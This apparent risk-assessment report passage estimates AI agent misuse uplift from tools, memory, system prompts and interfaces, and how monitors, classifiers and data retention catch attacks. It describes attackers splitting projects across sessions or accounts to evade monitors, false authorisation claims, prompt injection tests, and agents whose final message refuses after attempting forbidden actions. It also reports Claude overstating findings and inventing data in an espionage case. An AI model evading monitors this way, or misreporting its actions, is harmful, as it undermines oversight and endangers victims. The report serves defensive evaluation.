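In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could use a remote browser, a terminal for running code and a user's connected data sources. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as "High" for biological risk. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that this model could do so, but applied the classification to biology and chemistry as a precaution.

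OpenAI's precautionary classification of ChatGPT agent is weak evidence about the effect of tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a new model in the same family as the earlier o3, so both the weights and the tools changed. OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same classification in almost the same words, which suggests that it was responding at least partly to the models' growing knowledge. Outside specialists at SecureBio also tested ChatGPT agent, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page. To isolate the effect of the tools, testers would have to run the same biology tasks on the same model with the browser and terminal switched off.

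An espionage campaign provides more evidence about human labour. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group combined Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its own scaffold and mostly ordinary open-source security tools. It targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

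If those percentages referred to working hours, people would be doing 10 to 20% of the work, and the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. Anthropic did not explain the percentages in enough detail to support that conclusion. It also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so people presumably had to spend some of the saved time checking its output.

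Outside security researchers questioned how autonomous and how new the campaign was. They pointed to the small number of successful break-ins and the many tools that already automate parts of an attack. They also complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others investigate. The case is decent evidence that an agent can do much of the routine work in a real operation. We can't estimate uplift from it, because nobody knows how many break-ins the same group would have managed without Claude.

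### A five-step example

Small gains on individual steps can add up to a large gain for a whole attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has a 0.50 chance of completing each one with a chat assistant and a 0.63 chance with an agent's tools.

- Without the tools: 0.50⁵ ≈ 0.03
- With the tools: 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10

The chance per step rises by about a quarter, and the chance of completing the attack roughly triples. The result depends on several assumptions.

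The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that completing one doesn't change the attacker's chance of completing the next. In reality, someone who completes the first step is probably more skilled than average and so more likely to complete the second. In the extreme case, where an attacker either completes all five steps or fails at all of them, the overall chance rises only from 0.50 to 0.63. If the steps are positively related, the true increase lies somewhere between a quarter and a tripling.

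The estimate of 0.10 assumes that the tools help equally at every step. If they help at only three of the five, the overall chance rises to only about 0.06. ExploitBench suggests that gains may be uneven, since coaching helped GPT-5.5 in the middle of the attack but not at the end. Without coaching, the model triggered 27 of the flaws and gained partial control on 13 of those (48%). With coaching, it triggered 32 and gained partial control on 22 (69%). But it got beyond V8's sandbox on only two flaws without coaching and one with it.

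The 7-point increase from tools assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step. With two independent tries, the chance of completing a step is 0.75 without tools and about 0.86 with them. Tools then raise the overall chance from about 0.24 to 0.48. This only doubles the chance, but it adds 24 percentage points instead of 7.

The example assumes that the attack needs all five steps, that no safeguard intervenes, and that the attacker makes the same number of attempts with and without the tools. If the tools also halve the labour per attempt, the attacker could make 20 attempts a year instead of 10. The expected number of successful attacks would then rise more than sixfold, from about 0.3 a year without the tools to about 2 with them. Estimators should keep the labour saving separate from the success rate, so that no one counts it again when estimating the number of attempts.

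### Under-elicitation

A test can understate what tools add if the testers don't draw out the model's full ability, and the records of the runs often show this. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on only 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and the records showed that it often stopped after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times. These results come from one set of instructions, and a determined attacker would have tried others.

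Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they made a single attempt per task, used one set of instructions for most models and provided no specialist tools, any of which could lower the scores. Other signs of under-elicitation are a model that repeats the same command, which Wei and colleagues saw often, and a score that jumps after a minor change to the prompt. Under-elicitation can make tools look more or less useful than they are. For example, they will look too useful if testers work hard on the agent's scaffold but use a careless prompt for the chat baseline.

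The scoring rule can have a similar effect. ExploitGym counts a success only if the agent used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets, 69 more than its official score, because it sometimes found another way in. The stricter rule is useful for measuring a specific skill, but a criminal wouldn't care which flaw the agent used.

### Benchmark ceilings

When a model already completes nearly all the tasks in a test, better tools can barely raise its score. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on Anthropic's test of flaws in the Firefox browser, so a new scaffold could add at most two percentage points, even if it helped much more with harder targets. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the same problem in comparisons between models. Scores on many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to the maximum, and the large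 gap between the two models in building exploits became clear only with harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

At a ceiling, two configurations get almost the same very high score. Scores at the bottom of the scale can hide differences too. Claude Haiku 4.5 never gained partial control in ExploitBench, with or without coaching, so the test can't show whether coaching brought it any closer. An assessor who finds no effect from a tool should check that the scores were in the middle of the scale before concluding that the tool adds nothing. Harder tasks are the best remedy for a ceiling. On Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, where the model must find flaws in patched software by itself, Mythos 5.1 earned the top score on only 17 of roughly 830 targets. The time and cost per success can also reveal differences that the success rate no longer shows.

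### Missing steps

Tests on a computer leave out steps that a real attacker has to complete. This matters most in biology and chemistry, where an agent can search the literature and analyse data but a person still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Suppose that two of the five steps in the example are physical, with a 0.2 chance of success each, and that the tools don't help with them. A test of the other three steps would show an increase from 0.125 to 0.25, while the chance of completing the whole attack would rise from 0.005 to 0.01. The test would measure the doubling correctly but overstate the absolute risk by a factor of 25. It could also understate the tools' effect if the agent's help with planning or troubleshooting makes the laboratory work more likely to succeed.

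Cyber tests have gaps too. Lee and Brumley say that ExploitBench doesn't measure whether an exploit works reliably on an unfamiliar system, or the effort needed to turn it into a usable weapon. The main ExploitGym results come from software with its standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched them on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

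A high score doesn't show whether the tests covered every step of the threat scenario, so the assessor has to check for gaps. One way is to list each step beside the test that covers it. For steps without a test, the estimate needs other evidence, such as laboratory trials with people or the judgment of specialists, and the assessor should not assume that the tools help with those steps as much as they did in the tests.

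## Accounting for memory and work across sessions

The experiments on tools and scaffolds measured one run at a time. A serious criminal project may take weeks, and its success then also depends on what the model retains from earlier work and what records the provider still has.

"Memory" can refer to several parts of a deployment:

- Context management within a long task. A long task eventually outgrows the model's context. The scaffold can replace older material with a shorter version, which developers call compaction, or preserve the model's earlier reasoning.
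- Notes kept between sessions. The model writes facts and unfinished plans to a file and reads them when the user returns, perhaps weeks later.
- Records kept by the provider. These are logs of prompts and replies. The model doesn't read them, but monitoring software and sometimes staff can.

Context management and notes can help a user achieve more, while the provider's records can help it detect misuse. An estimator can't tell which of these has changed if the product description lists only "memory on".

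Notes kept between sessions can raise or lower the misuse risk. They let an attacker resume a project without explaining it again, but they may also show the model earlier requests that reveal a harmful purpose, so that it refuses. If the provider stores the notes, its monitors have a convenient summary to check. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), a paper on detecting misuse across sessions, calls memory "a double-edged sword" but leaves it out of its experiments.

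Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project would succeed 10% of the time without notes and 15% with them if nobody intervened. Without notes, the provider stops 20% of the projects that would have succeeded, leaving a risk of 8%. If the provider still stops 20% with notes, the risk rises to 12%. If the notes help the provider stop 50%, the risk falls to 7.5%.

Misuse risk also depends on whether users can edit the notes, since they could then keep the useful parts and delete the incriminating ones. Attackers can also keep their own notes and paste them into a new session, so the memory feature may mostly save labour for a skilled user.

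### The ARC-AGI-3 comparison

The clearest measurement of the effect of context management comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

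The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The table compares the harnesses at the same settings and gives the cost of each test, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
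| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |

The gap is 36 percentage points at the highest effort and 80 at low effort, so no single "memory effect" can be applied to other configurations. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the Provider Adapter.

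This comparison of two harnesses measures puzzle-solving, not misuse. It shows that the same weights can score very differently depending on how the harness handles context, so a score means little without a description of the harness. Both harnesses carry some information forward, so it doesn't compare memory with no memory. It also doesn't separate the effect of preserved reasoning from that of compaction, or test the use of notes kept between sessions. The gain could well be smaller for a coding agent, which can reread files it has already written.

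OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later result for Astra makes the claim more credible. Anthropic gave two of its models file-based notes in the card game Slay the Spire and found that the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times more than they improved the weaker Opus 4.8's. An estimate of what memory adds may therefore go out of date when a stronger model replaces the one tested.

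### Why a divided project is harder to recognise

Someone who openly asks for something harmful in a single request reveals their goal. If they split the work into parts, each part may look ordinary, and only the attacker knows how the parts fit together. Isak and Dressman point out that the agent starts afresh in each session, while the attacker keeps everything from earlier sessions. A monitor that reads one session at a time can't connect it to the others, and a monitor that follows one account can't connect it to a second one. No company can read the requests a user sends to a competitor's model.

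One study tested detectors on 336 scenarios that mixed attack attempts with ordinary conversations. Judging each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks. The study's own detector, which checks each session for components of known kinds of attack and adds them to a running list for that user, caught 75.0%. A simpler method, which picks the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judges them together, caught 72.0%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from looking across sessions, rather than from keeping a running list. A major limitation of the running list is that it can only find attacks whose components an expert has written down in advance.

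Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, also judged users by their most suspicious requests. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. With Llama-3-70B as the detector, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller model trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Detection got worse when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all the requests to one person.

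A later paper with the same first author drops that assumption. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and examines a group more closely when suspicion builds up. They tested it on hacking tasks hidden in simulated traffic:

- With 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 81 to 87% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a false-positive rate of 2.7%.
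- With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%.

Harmful conversations make up a far smaller share of a real service's traffic than of either test. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them, so it would probably choose a stricter threshold for interrupting and catch fewer attacks.

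Brown and Bhargav's team counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it, even if the attacker had already obtained most of what they needed. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) also score timing in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They generated about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts and marked a "harm window" in the harmful ones, from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. Each transcript covers a single conversation, so this is easier than linking sessions. With false positives limited to 10%, most monitors flagged 78 to 96% of the divided harmful tasks, but the first flag fell inside the window in only 14 to 50%.

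Nearly all of the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag can still count as a success in a misuse estimate, since it could stop the attacker. But Pramod and colleagues found that early flags often fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, so an estimator should count them as successes only if the provider would act on such weak evidence. A flag that comes after the attacker has what they need should count as a miss.

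These tests leave out projects divided among different companies' models. Isak and Dressman expect that sending each part to whichever model is worst at recognising it would make attacks more successful, but they didn't test this.

### What data retention adds

A monitor can connect sessions only if some record of them still exists. Anthropic reconstructed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign from separate sessions, according to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, introduced with Fable 5, also covers traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic said it would not train models on the data and would log all human access to it. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's current policy page, gives 30 days as the default minimum, after which Anthropic deletes the data unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it.

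Retention has uses beyond linking sessions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* points out that stolen login details are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Retention also lets the provider search the past month's traffic for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak.

If a provider keeps transcripts for thirty days and an attacker works in five sessions two weeks apart, the records never contain more than three of those sessions at once. The provider could keep a short summary of each session for longer, such as the row of yes-or-no marks that Isak and Dressman's detector produces. But a long-term record of who seems suspicious creates a privacy problem.

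The rule also applies only to certain models. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic didn't set a similar requirement for its latest Opus model. If a customer with a zero-retention agreement used both Fable and Opus on a project, the record of that project could be incomplete.

The privacy objection is that Anthropic stores everyone's work to find a few attackers. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the retention rule overrode zero-retention agreements businesses had already negotiated, and customers could not opt out. Many of Anthropic's customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. Pramod and colleagues also call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions"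 and treat its false positives as an ethical question.

Anthropic responded by letting businesses hold the 30 days of records themselves, under their own encryption keys. It began rolling out an early version in late November 2026, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Software periodically scans the records and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds a possible attack, but Anthropic can't read the transcripts.

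This should work fairly well against a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password, because the customer wants to stop them too. It is weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the customer reviews the evidence. Anthropic would probably find it harder to link activity across several customers from alerts alone. In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system with a similar aim, which CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes as safety monitoring without retention of prompts and outputs.

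The configuration record should therefore state who holds the logs as well as how long they last.

### A test plan for memory

None of these experiments measures how memory changes misuse. The evidence on performance comes from games, and the tests of detection across sessions didn't vary what the model remembers. There is no direct evidence on how much notes kept between sessions help with a harmful project, whether they make the model refuse more often, or whether a monitor that reads them catches more attacks.

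An assessor could start by running the same projects under three conditions:

| Condition | When the context fills up | When a new session starts |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The oldest material drops out | The model starts blank |
| Memory within a task | The scaffold compacts the material and preserves reasoning | The model starts blank |
| Memory between sessions | The scaffold compacts the material and preserves reasoning | The model reads its notes from earlier sessions |

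As in the tests of tools, everything else should stay the same, including the total budget. Each project has to be too long for the context window and need several sessions, because otherwise the conditions would barely differ. The harmful projects should follow the threat scenario in an isolated environment, and each needs a legitimate counterpart with similar steps. In all three conditions, a simulated user should supply the same short summary at the start of every session, since a real attacker could do that without any memory feature.

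To measure task success, testers should record whether the project was finished, how many steps succeeded, what it cost and how much work the user had to do. They should turn off blocking classifiers for these runs. They should count the model's own refusals separately, because refusals may rise when the model can read its old notes.

Testers can measure detection without new runs by giving each saved session a realistic date and putting the transcripts through the same monitor in three ways: one session at a time, with a 30-day record for each user, and with that record plus the model's notes. They should set the monitor's threshold on a separate set of legitimate projects. When Pramod and colleagues did this for one model, the share of well-timed flags on divided tasks was about 12 percentage points lower on average than when they picked the best threshold on the test data. Testers should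 report the share of harmful projects flagged before the attacker has what they need and the share of legitimate projects flagged by mistake.

The most useful figure for a risk estimate is the share of harmful projects that finish without a timely flag. Testers should count these projects directly. Suppose 40 of 100 projects finish and the monitor flags 50 of the 100 in time. Multiplying the share that finish by the share not flagged in time gives an estimate of 20 undetected completions. But if 35 of the flagged projects are among the 40 that finish, the true number is 5. This could easily happen, because a project that gets further leaves more evidence.

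Saved transcripts can't show what an attacker would do after a block or a ban. To learn that, testers would need live runs in which the simulated attacker can respond.

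## Testing refusals under different system prompts and interfaces

The tests of tools, scaffolds and memory mostly measured what a user could achieve with a model that complies. But models refuse many harmful requests, and how often they refuse depends on the system prompt and on whether they are answering questions or taking actions.

### What a system prompt changes

The system prompt is the first text in the model's context, and developers train models to give it more weight than the user's messages. The same model can therefore refuse a request under one system prompt and comply with it under another.

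An operator can use the system prompt to make a model refuse more requests, for example by telling a shop's assistant to decline anything unrelated to its products. The operator can also make the model refuse fewer requests, by telling it to answer as fully as possible or to use its tools before replying. Some operators may falsely claim that users are authorised to do something, such as test a company's network for weaknesses. The model usually can't check this claim, and an honest security firm might write the same sentence.

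Anthropic used about 4,100 simulated sessions, in which another model tried to draw out bad behaviour, to test whether its models accept unverifiable claims of authorisation. Mythos 5.1 accepted them more readily than Claude Opus 5 and about as readily as Mythos 5. Assessors should therefore repeat their harmful test requests with a false claim of authorisation added. Training the model to reject all such claims would shut out real security testers, so it is better for someone outside the model to verify them, as trusted access programmes do.

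A prompt that increases refusals may help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just make the model more cautious about everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects by giving 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

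d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and a lower c means that it is more willing to refuse.

The prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.553 under prompts that favoured direct answers and 0.302 under prompts that favoured refusal. All 13 models had a lower c under the prompts that favoured refusal. Effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. If d′ stayed at 2.4, the average drop in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%. Evidence for the three most advanced models in the sample is limited because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each on only 28 to 30 requests.

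Models also differ in how much an operator's system prompt changes how often they refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave five models 36 questions from legitimate biology research under four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals in the wider study had the same stated reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that they came from the company's access path rather than from the model's weights. If so, the Anthropic models' rates were stable partly because the operator's prompt can't change that access path. Because the questions were legitimate, the study measures how prompts affect caution but not how well they stop attackers.

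Leaving limits out of a system prompt can matter as much as adding permissions. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, an agent at a simulated investment firm had to email clients. A manager pressed it to reach more people but never asked for anything unlawful. The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the system prompt stated who was eligible, and in 13 of 15 when the prompt described the job only vaguely.

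### Fable 5.1 with and without a system prompt

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 both on the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai, the company's consumer chat service, with a nearly final version of that service's system prompt. The single-request tests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. A response counted as harmless if it did not facilitate the requested harm, so both refusals and safe redirections qualified. Neither setting included the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in production, such as real-time classifiers.

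| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 0% | 0.34% |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations, child safety | 84% | 100% |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations, suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations, elections | 90% | 88% |

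On single requests, failures fell about elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%. Given Anthropic's margins of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 8-fold to 16-fold. The drawback was that the model refused about one in 300 harmless requests. This looks like a better trade-off than the general shift towards caution that Gupta and Tanwisuth found, but this can't be confirmed from the figures, because d′ is undefined when a model refuses no harmless requests.

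Some of the failures were minor. Anthropic graded strictly, and the model often declined the explicit request but then gave practical details to try to reduce harm. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on the API mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. The elevenfold figure is an average over many subjects, so an assessor estimating the risk of a cyberattack should look for results on cyberattacks.

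The child-safety result shows that the gap can be wider in long conversations. These tests used a simulated user who tried to steer the model towards harm over several turns. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The system prompt stays in the context throughout a conversation, which may be why it helped. The prompt made no clear difference in the election tests, where the small fall was within the margin of error, so assessors can't assume that long conversations always widen the gap.

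### The chance of a failure in 20 tries

An attacker who meets a refusal can try again. If each try has the same chance f of producing a harmful response, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response in n tries is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For 20 tries this gives:

- API without a system prompt: 1 − 0.9467²⁰ ≈ 67%
- claude.ai: 1 − 0.9953²⁰ ≈ 9%

The advantage of the claude.ai prompt falls from elevenfold for one try to about sevenfold for 20. After 100 tries, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would be about 38% with the prompt and more than 99% without it, so persistence would remove most of the advantage.

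Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. In the extreme case, 5.33% of requests would always get a harmful response and the rest never would. Repeating one randomly chosen request 20 times would then have a 5.33% chance of producing a harmful response, far below the 67% expected if attempts were independent.

A security test of Fable 5.1 gives an idea of how much an attack's chance of success can vary between scenarios. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The attacks were prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads, which differs from misuse by the agent's own user. Without Anthropic's detectors for such attacks, 9.26% of attempts succeeded. The attacker never succeeded in nine of the scenarios, although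 it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40 if every attempt had independently had a 9.26% chance.

Attackers also change their requests. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), which tested GPT-4-series models, warns that a model may look robust when tested with a single wording but fail after a minor rephrasing. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts. But repeated harmful requests can also get the attacker's account closed. Testers should therefore let a simulated attacker adapt over a fixed number of tries and record whether the whole attempt succeeds, instead of extrapolating from single requests.

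### When a protective prompt earns credit

A protective system prompt should lower a misuse estimate only if a malicious user can't remove it or reach the same model through another interface.

A claude.ai user can't delete Anthropic's prompt, but may be able to buy API access and write their own. For an attacker willing to do that, the 94.67% figure is the relevant one, provided the attacker's own prompt doesn't reduce refusals further. Similarly, a strict prompt on a shop's customer-service assistant protects the shop from embarrassment, but someone planning a serious crime can use the same model elsewhere.

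If only some malicious users would switch to the API, the prompt still lowers the estimated risk, but by less. For example, if a quarter of them switched and the rest stayed on claude.ai, the average failure rate would be 0.75 × 0.47% + 0.25 × 5.33% ≈ 1.7%. That is about a third of the API rate, compared with an eleventh if nobody switched. This estimate may still overstate the prompt's benefit, because the people who switch are probably more determined and more skilled than those who stay.

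Giving full credit for refusals observed in one interface makes sense when the threat scenario involves someone who can reach the model only through that interface, such as an employee using a locked-down company assistant, or someone acting on impulse who is unlikely to look for another. The assessor should record which of these applies. Anthropic encourages developers who build on the API to add protective prompts, which is sensible advice for protecting their ordinary users but does nothing to stop a malicious developer.

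### Refusal by agents

Anthropic also tested whether the model refuses to carry out harmful work as an agent. It gave Mythos 5.1 the tools and system prompt of Claude Code and ran 61 malicious requests, such as creating malware, ten times each. The model refused 90.3% of the time. It also completed 98.4% of runs on 61 permitted requests, many of them on sensitive security subjects. In a separate test, again without production safeguards, the model could operate a computer through its screen or command line. It refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks, which covered surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse.

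Both figures are below the 94.67% for chat, but the differences don't isolate the effect of the interface. The chat and agent tests used different requests, and the chat tests gave credit for harmless answers as well as refusals. The Claude Code figure also includes the effect of a system prompt that an attacker with API access could leave out. To measure the effect of the interface, testers have to use the same requests in both settings.

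Early evidence of a gap came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and from a 2024 study of browser agents by Kumar and colleagues. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that in Kumar's study, a GPT-4o agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. GPT-4o is now old, and the newer studies suggest that the gap varies greatly.

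*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reused AgentHarm's requests to test eight openly available models, changing the setup in steps from chat to action. The table shows the share of harmful requests that five of the models refused.

| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent-style prompt, no tools | Tools available, told to reply in words | Tools available, told to act |
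|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

An agent-style system prompt made little difference by itself. The models refused less often once they had tools, even when the prompt told them to reply in words. Across the eight models, the refusal rate fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from ordinary chat to the last column. Part of this drop comes from the explicit instruction to act, which a malicious user could easily give. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the testers turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible, so the larger drops may not carry over to the best commercial models.

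The gap was much smaller in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on harmful requests with images. Every model failed to refuse more often with tools for zooming in, reading text, labelling images and running code. The failure rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image had almost the same effect as a real one, so using a tool seems to matter more than what it returns. The models were still only answering questions, so the results may understate the gap for requests to take harmful actions.

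System prompts also affect how often agents make forbidden tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six commercial and openly available models simulated business tools and sent them requests, most of which used jailbreak techniques. GPT-5.2 avoided every forbidden tool call in 31% of runs under a neutral prompt, 73% under a prompt that stressed safety and 16% under one that encouraged tool use. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 80%, 95% and 74%. Claude did better largely because it used no tools in most of its runs under the neutral prompt. When the six models did use tools under that prompt, they avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time.

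Even with a safety prompt, a model may use tools to carry out harmful requests like those it refuses in chat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests that five openly available models had refused in chat and gave the models matching requests with tools. Between 10% and 52% of the matching requests led to an unsafe tool call. Compared with a neutral prompt, a prompt with safety reminders cut the rate from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral-7B. Some of these failures might have occurred without tools, since a model that refuses a request once may grant it the next time.

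Testers also need to score what an agent does, because its words can be misleading. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2's final message was a refusal in 266 of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, but in 211 of those it had already attempted a forbidden action. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the request as a manipulation attempt in its reasoning, but then tried to read four sets of secret credentials. It assumed that the tools' access controls would decide whether the user had permission, which is reasonable only if someone has set up those controls.

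### The share of harmful attempts refused

Let r be the share of harmful attempts that the model refuses. An attempt is a malicious user's whole effort to reach the goal in the threat scenario, including rewordings and fresh starts. It counts as refused only if the model never gives the harmful help or takes the harmful action. The share of attempts that the model does not refuse is 1 − r.

As an invented example, suppose r is 0.5 for a chat assistant and 0.2 for an agent with the same weights. Out of 100 harmful attempts, 50 would get past refusal in chat and 80 with the agent, or 1.6 times as many. Both values of r are far below Anthropic's figures because those are for single requests or tasks. With 20 independent tries per attempt, Anthropic's chat figures would give an r of about 0.33 on the API and 0.91 on claude.ai. The agent's r is lower in the example because agents refused less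 often in the matched tests, although the difference could be much smaller for some models.

A real estimate needs a value of r for each configuration and threat scenario. Testers can measure r by giving a simulated attacker the same goal and number of tries in each configuration, under the least protective system prompt available to that attacker. They should also test similar but harmless requests to see whether a higher r comes from better judgment or general caution.

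The quantity r covers only the model's own refusals. Blocks by a classifier outside the model belong in a separate term.

An attempt can fail even if the model doesn't refuse it. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that a research agent called DrugAgent explicitly refused an average of 8.7% of harmful requests, but attacks on it succeeded only 1.3% of the time. Analysts should therefore multiply 1 − r, the share of attempts not refused, by the chance that an attempt succeeds when it isn't refused. If the success rate comes from tests in which the model sometimes refused, testers have to exclude the refused runs before applying r, or the refusals will be counted twice.

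## Crediting classifiers, monitoring and enforcement

When a model doesn't refuse a harmful request, measures outside the model may still stop the attacker. The developer can block an exchange as it happens, review it later, or act against the account. Each measure can interrupt only the steps of the attack that haven't happened yet.

- **Blocking** keeps the answer from the attacker, or stops the agent before it acts. It is the only one of these measures that can stop an attack which takes a single session, but it has to work with what is visible at that moment.
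- **Later review** can draw on more evidence, including other sessions, but the attacker keeps whatever the model has already provided. It prevents later steps only if someone acts on it.
- **Account action** ends the attacker's access until they get another account. A report to the police can also interrupt steps that don't involve the model.

Suppose a criminal uses an agent to break into a company's network in six hours, then spends two weeks copying data and demanding a ransom. A classifier could stop the break-in. A review the next morning would be too late for that, but if it led to a quick warning, the company might still save most of its data. Banning the account at that point would mainly protect future victims.

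### How Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards work

Fable 5.1 has a two-stage system for blocking cyber misuse. A probe, a low-compute calculation on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then assesses those exchanges, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

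The design follows *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system developed at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a technique that produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. These figures shouldn't be applied to Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, because cyber misuse is harder to identify when programmers send many legitimate requests that resemble it.

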